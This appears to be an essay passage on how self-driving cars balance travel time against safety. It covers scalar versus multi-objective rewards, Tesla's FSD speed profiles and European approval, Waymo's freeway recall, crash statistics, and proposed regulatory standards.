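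*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) defends this approach against *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues), which states that a scalar reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives". Vamplew and colleagues reply that a weighted sum limits which policies a computer can find, and that a scalar cannot represent lexical priority. They add that a system with separate rewards can learn about goals it may need in future, while one that receives only a total has no basis for adapting when the goal changes.

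In their example, a self-driving car should minimise travel time, energy use and the expected harm to its occupants, other people, animals and property. The right trade-off between these goals may not be linear. Its engineers are probably neither ethicists nor lawyers, and may not be responsible for it once it is on the road, so other people will have to choose the trade-off and will need a clear explanation of the options.

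Silver and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They treat multi-objective methods as solutions to special cases, and argue that a solution to the general problem, which they take to be maximising one cumulative reward, also solves the special cases. Vamplew and colleagues counter that the scalar method is the special case, because a single reward is a list of length one. This is true of the notation, but it doesn't settle much, because goals that need a list violate one of the axioms that Bowling and colleagues set out. A defender of lists must then show that such goals are reasonable. The clearest example in the dispute is strict priority for safety, which is hard to defend once risk is involved.

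### Three routes that a weighted sum cannot rank

Three routes can illustrate the argument about weighted sums. If a route takes t minutes and its risk is r expected deaths per hundred million trips, a weighted sum gives it the score t + w·r, where w is the weight of risk and a lower score is better.

| Route | Minutes | Risk | Score with w = 0.5 | Score with w = 0.75 | Score t + 0.05r² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
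| A | 10 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 15 |
| B | 13 | 6 | 16 | 17.5 | 14.8 |
| C | 15 | 2 | 16 | 16.5 | 15.2 |

Route B is a reasonable compromise, since it is safer than A and faster than C, but no weighted sum ranks it first. B beats A only if 13 + 6w < 10 + 10w, which requires w > 0.75. B beats C only if 13 + 6w < 15 + 2w, which requires w < 0.5. No weight meets both conditions, so as w rises, the best route changes directly from A to C.

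The score t + 0.05r² does select B. It is also a single number, but each additional unit of risk raises it by more than the last. The failure therefore comes from using linear weights, and a different single number can avoid it. To use this score as a reward, the engineer would have to add the risk accumulated so far to the state.

It is less obvious that anyone should want B. A fleet that sends 45 percent of its cars along A and 55 percent along C has an average trip of 12.75 minutes and an average risk of 5.6, compared with 13 minutes and a risk of 6 for B. A planner who cares only about total hours and total deaths should therefore never choose B, and in that case the weighted sum gives the right result by excluding it.

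Some people have good reasons to prefer B. If a passenger's train leaves in 14 minutes, they will miss it on route C, and a lottery between A and C will make them miss it more often than not. A reward that adds 5 points for a missed train and sets w at 1 gives A, B and C scores of 20, 19 and 22. B's score is the lowest and therefore the best, and it also beats the lottery's average of 21.2. This reward is still one number. The original sum failed to select B because it left out missing the train, which mattered to the passenger.

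The problem also doesn't affect the basic choice of speed in the 10 km example, where every speed is best at some exchange rate. Gaps like the one around B arise when the car has only a few distinct options.

### What separate rewards add in practice

A list of options can help people discover what they prefer, even if one number can express that preference. Officials who could not say how many hours a death is worth might still manage to choose between 10 minutes with 10 deaths per hundred million trips and 15 minutes with 2. A computer can prepare the options by finding a *coverage set*, which contains a best policy for every combining function under consideration. The officials then choose from this set instead of guessing a weight beforehand.

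The engineer has to choose carefully which functions to include. If they are all weighted sums, the coverage set for the three routes contains only A and C, and the officials never learn that B exists. The list can also become too long to be useful. Eight attributes with only three possible weights each give 6,561 combinations, far more than anybody could compare.

Separate rewards also make the weights easier to change without retraining the car, as Gigaflow's design allows. Vamplew and colleagues think this matters because people are unlikely to specify the right objective on the first attempt, and their priorities will change. They propose a cycle in which a system learns policies for many trade-offs, somebody selects one, the system acts, and people review the results and adjust the selection.

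Reviews of this kind need a record of the car's predictions. Suppose a car overtakes a cyclist on a narrow road and hits her. An investigator can learn very little from a log that contains only the totals, −41.7 points for overtaking and −41.9 for waiting. If the log also records that overtaking would save nine seconds at a 1 in 20 million chance of a death, the investigator can calculate that the car overtook for a saving of 50,000 hours per expected death, less than a tenth of the official American rate. The investigator can then check whether the weight or the risk estimate was wrong. However, a car with a scalar reward can also record each term before adding them up, so the need for such records is only a weak reason to train the car with a list of separate rewards.

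Vamplew and colleagues also suggest that a system could recognise when a trade-off is new to it and either leave the decision to a responsible person or shut down safely. They acknowledge that there is not always time for this. In their example, a parrot flies into the production line of an automated factory, and the system must act at once and report afterwards. A car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres every second, so it will usually have to act at once too. Stopping on a busy road also involves a trade-off between delay and risk.

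However many policies the coverage set contains, the car follows only one on each trip. Anyone who picks route A over route C accepts 8 more expected deaths per hundred million trips to save five minutes a trip, which implies an exchange rate below about 1.04 million hours per death. The same applies to a customer who selects a faster driving mode.

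## Who sets the trade-off for cars on the road

People who drive recent Teslas can select a faster or slower mode, whereas Waymo makes that choice for passengers in its taxis. The two products also differ in who is responsible for the result. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human has to watch the road and take over when necessary. Waymo's software does all the driving without supervision in the areas and conditions it can handle.

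### Tesla's speed profiles

Tesla's American owner's manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, lists five speed profiles. Under Sloth, the default, the car stays below the speed limit. Chill keeps it in slower lanes with few lane changes, and Standard matches the flow of traffic. Under Hurry, the car drives faster and changes lanes more often, and Mad Max increases both further. The software also uses the posted limit, the speed of other vehicles and past data from other Teslas.

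Drivers used to have more exact control. The April 2025 edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* described a setting for how far above the detected speed limit the car could go, as a percentage. SlashGear's *Man Gets Busted For Speeding* dates the removal of this offset to July 2026, but the removal began earlier. Version 14 of the software started to reach cars on 7 October 2025, according to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14 comes with the laziest speed profile named ‘Sloth’* (2025). In the release notes, which Tesla Oracle reproduces, Tesla says the scroll wheel now changes the speed profile instead of the exact offset. The July date may refer to a later update that reached more cars. The European edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* still describes an offset, so it has not been removed everywhere.

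An offset at least let customers work out what they were choosing. In the 10 km example, driving 10 percent above a limit of 50 km/h saves 65 seconds a trip and makes sense only at a rate below about 400,000 hours per death, well under the official American rate of 651,000. Somebody who picks Hurry can't make this calculation, because the manual gives neither a speed nor a risk for it. Tesla's notes, in the copy at Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, state only that a more assertive profile has a higher maximum speed.

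Tesla's profiles let customers choose among several trade-offs between speed and safety. Each profile could in principle be the best policy for a different scalar reward, so offering several is not evidence against using one number per customer. But Tesla designs the profiles, and the pedestrians who bear part of the risk have no say in which one a customer uses.

The customer also gets the speeding ticket. In August 2026, police in Parker, Colorado, stopped a Tesla doing 64 mph in a 45 mph zone. The driver blamed the software, but police told him he was still legally responsible. TechRadar's *'I wasn’t driving. I had Autopilot on'* describes this case and another in which a journalist's car reached 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone in Standard mode. Holding drivers responsible is reasonable because they can overrule the car at any moment, but it would be fairer if they could also set a maximum speed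 in km/h.

### The Belgian test and Tesla's case for speeding

The Belgian mobility organisation johanna.be tested FSD on streets where people walk and cycle. Jalopnik's *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving* gives the European Cyclists' Federation's summary of the results. The car sped in 55 percent of the 30 km/h zones tested, averaging 44 km/h. It also sped in 5 of 12 residential zones where children may play across the whole street. It repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists in streets where Belgian law forbids this, and on one drive the supervising driver aborted four attempts to pass the same cyclist.

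Driving at 44 km/h instead of 30 saves 38 seconds per kilometre. If deaths rise with the fourth power of speed, the higher speed makes a death about 4.6 times as likely. That would be a terrible trade on a street full of children, but much of the speeding may come from a wrong limit in the software. In 90 percent of the 30 km/h zones, the screen showed a limit of 50, even when the car had correctly read a 30 sign moments before. A better trade-off between time and deaths would not correct that error. The testers also found the car generally courteous: it gave pedestrians and cyclists space, yielded early and slowed for a cat.

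Other speeding is deliberate. In the European software, a feature called Contextual Max Speed lets the car raise its own maximum speed based on what its cameras detect. In *Article 39*, its safety case to European regulators, Tesla asks for exemptions from UN Regulation 171, the international rules for driver assistance. One exemption would let the car exceed the detected speed limit to suit the surrounding traffic.

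Tesla's evidence is 708 randomly selected moments in Europe when one of its cars was above the speed limit and at least one other vehicle was travelling the same way. Tesla excluded moments in slow traffic, which left 680. In 98 percent of these, the Tesla was no faster than the median of the vehicles around it, and in the other 12 it was no faster than the fastest one.

This is weaker than it sounds because every moment in the sample had another vehicle ahead or behind, and a car following another can hardly go faster than it for long. The study therefore cannot show how FSD behaves on an empty street past a school, or how often it speeds.

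Matching the traffic has some merit, because a much slower car may provoke risky overtaking. But it lets the other drivers set the trade-off between speed and safety. If most of them drive at 60 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, the Tesla adopts their trade-off, including any mistakes they make about the time saved. And as more cars match the traffic, fewer are left to keep its speed down to the limit.

In April 2026, after more than a year and a half of testing, the Dutch vehicle authority RDW gave Tesla's FSD a type approval that is provisionally valid in the Netherlands. RDW stresses that a car with the system is not self-driving. Lithuania and then Estonia accepted the Dutch approval. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, reports this with some alarm in *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* (2026).

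Sweden's Transport Administration took a stricter position, opposing EU-wide approval of Tesla's supervised self-driving technology unless Tesla removed the car's ability to exceed speed limits. It set out this position in a letter of 30 April to the responsible EU committee, according to World Auto Forum's *Sweden may oppose Tesla’s supervised self-driving tech in Europe over speeding concerns*. The committee was to discuss the matter in June and vote later.

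The Swedish demand is easy to combine with a single reward, since the car could maximise that reward while staying within the limit. At the official American values, the best speed in the 10 km example is 48 km/h, so a limit of 50 changes nothing. But for a car with a tenth of the risk at every speed, the best speed is 76 km/h, and holding it to 50 adds about 5 million hours of travel for each extra death prevented at the margin, nearly eight times the official rate. Cities may want the limit anyway, for quiet streets or because nobody has yet shown that the car is that safe. Still, limits written for human drivers add more travel time for each death they prevent as cars become safer.

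### Waymo's freeway suspension

Waymo sets the trade-off for its passengers when it updates its software and decides where its cars may go. The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that the company had been making its cars more assertive in city traffic. In November 2025, Waymo began taking some paying passengers onto freeways in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, according to Axios' *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars* (2025). EVMagz reports that the company expected freeway access to cut ride times by up to half.

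Waymo stopped freeway driving six months later. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones on 11 and 19 April 2026. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes, and the next day Waymo restricted freeway driving again. It then recalled all 3,871 vehicles capable of driverless freeway operation.

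Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zones, or may have recognised them but "inappropriately" prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards. The second is a mistake in weighing one danger against another, and a car can make it even if it weighs time against safety perfectly. The updated software gives construction zones more priority and slows the car when it may be in one. Outsiders can't tell whether Waymo did this by changing a weight or by introducing a new ranking.

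Alvarez (2026) reports in *Waymo is bringing freeway routes back, starting with Phoenix* that public freeway rides returned to Phoenix on Wednesday 29 July, about ten weeks after the second suspension. Miami, Los Angeles and the Bay Area were to follow "soon", according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

Suspending a service also trades time for safety, though the company may never have calculated the trade-off. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 trips a day each took 15 minutes longer for those ten weeks. Passengers would have lost about 175,000 hours. At the official American rate, the suspension would be worth that loss only if it prevented more than about 0.27 expected deaths. Nobody knows how many it prevented, and an estimate should also account for any risk the cars added on the city streets they used instead. I would not expect any company to do this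 calculation before pulling its cars off a road where they were driving between cones, and the company was probably right not to wait for one.

### What the crash record shows

The best independent comparison is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. It found that Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68 percent lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same four cities. Waymo's cars also had 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile.

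In those years, companies had to report scrapes that no ordinary driver would mention to the police, so the researchers read the crash reports and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. They kept about 22 percent of the 736 crashes on public roads across all companies. Human drivers leave around half of their crashes unreported, so the comparison may understate Waymo's advantage.

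It has other limits. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that Waymo's driverless cars used no freeways in those years and often drive empty, which lowers the injury rate because fewer people can be hurt. The results also varied by city. Crashes were 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

In newer figures of its own, covering more than 270 million miles up to June 2026, Waymo reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. These figures are good evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers. But as with Gigaflow's simulated cars, we can infer little from a low crash rate about the exchange rate between speed and safety.

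### Averages and descriptions of conduct

A regulator can require a low average rate of harm. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles gives an indicative figure of one death per ten million hours of operation. In the 10 km example, a car with the assumed risk would meet it only at 36 km/h or below, while a car with a tenth of that risk could drive at 58 km/h. Such an average is compatible with a single reward, but it doesn't specify how much extra risk is acceptable to save time. Because the rate is hourly, time spent in traffic jams, where deaths are rare, also lowers a company's average.

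Other rules describe how a car should drive. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles that make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. The standard relies on the trade-off good drivers already make between speed and safety, without stating what it is. A court could probably decide that a careful driver leaves a cyclist more than 20 centimetres of room, but not whether a careful driver does 48 km/h or 52 on a clear road. The engineer still has to choose a number within the range that careful people would accept.

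American officials want requirements that are easier to test. Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that NHTSA plans to identify "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and tests to measure them. Jonathan Morrison, who heads the agency, wants manufacturers to know with certainty whether a vehicle meets the requirements, and hopes to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends.

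A pass-or-fail test works as a limit on the objective, because a car that fails cannot make up for it by arriving sooner. But whether a car passes depends heavily on who designs the test. On routes in six European cities, Tesla counted 649 passes in 652 school-zone tests, where a pass meant that the safety driver did not need to intervene. During a 100-day trial in Australia, researchers had to intervene more than 90 percent of the time at time-restricted speed limits such as school zones, according to the University of Queensland (2026). Different signs may explain much of the gap, but a manufacturer could honestly claim that its cars handle school zones based on the first result, even if they do not by the standard of the second.

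Tests can also miss rare failures. A car that passes 1,000 independent tests in a row could still fail about one time in 330, an alarming rate for a crossing it uses every day. And testing for a competence such as "slows for school buses" does not determine how fast the car should drive on an ordinary street, where several speeds would look competent.

### Ten times safer, and never worse

Families for Safe Streets, an American organisation that supports crash victims, has proposed a stricter standard called the *Gain & Guard Rule*. Automated vehicles would have to be at least ten times safer than human drivers on average, and never worse than humans in any single *operational design domain*, meaning a set of roads and conditions in which the car may drive. The organisation's policy counsel, Marco Conner, explains the rule in Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands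 of Lives*.

The two halves do different work, as an invented example shows.

| | Share of driving | Human deaths per billion km | Automated car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 99% | 4 | 0.2 |
| Snow | 1% | 12 | 16 |
| All driving | 100% | 4.1 | 0.36 |

This car passes the first half because it is more than eleven times safer than humans on average, but it fails the second because it is a third more dangerous than a human in snow. The tenfold average alone would allow it, because snow is such a small share of the driving that good results in clear weather outweigh the bad results in snow. A much stricter average would exclude this car, but it would still allow a car that was equally dangerous in some rarer condition.

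An engineer could still build a compliant car with a single reward. Driving 7 percent slower in snow would reduce the car's deaths there to the human level, and a higher penalty for deaths in snow would produce that speed. But the car would then give up more time to save a life in snow than in sunshine, as happens with any set of separate limits. Conner would presumably accept that, because the second half is meant to stop companies from using good results in one place to excuse bad ones in another.

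The rule would also stop companies from using all their safety gains to make cars faster. At its best speed of 76 km/h, the car with a tenth of the human risk would be less than twice as safe as a human driving at 50 km/h. It would have to drive at 50 km/h too to be ten times as safe as that human. A car that is only as safe as a human at the same speed would have to slow to 28 km/h to comply.

Whether Waymo would meet the standard depends on which crashes are counted. According to IIHS figures, its cars are about three times safer when all police-reportable crashes are counted and five times safer when only injury crashes are. By Waymo's own count, they are twenty times safer for serious injuries. Conner thinks early evidence suggests the standard is achievable, and wants it to rise eventually to a hundred times safer.

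If a regulator delays a car that is five times safer than a human driver, some of the people who would have used it will drive themselves and crash more often. A rule that causes such a delay saves lives overall only if it pushes companies to improve quickly enough to make up for the extra crashes.

It would also be hard to verify for deaths. To show with 95 percent confidence that the car in the table is no worse than a human in snow, a company would need about 250 million km of snow driving without a death. If 1 percent of its driving were in snow, it would have to drive 25 billion km in total, nearly sixty times as far as Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026. A regulator would have to judge most domains by minor crashes or simulations, and trust that these predict fatal crashes.
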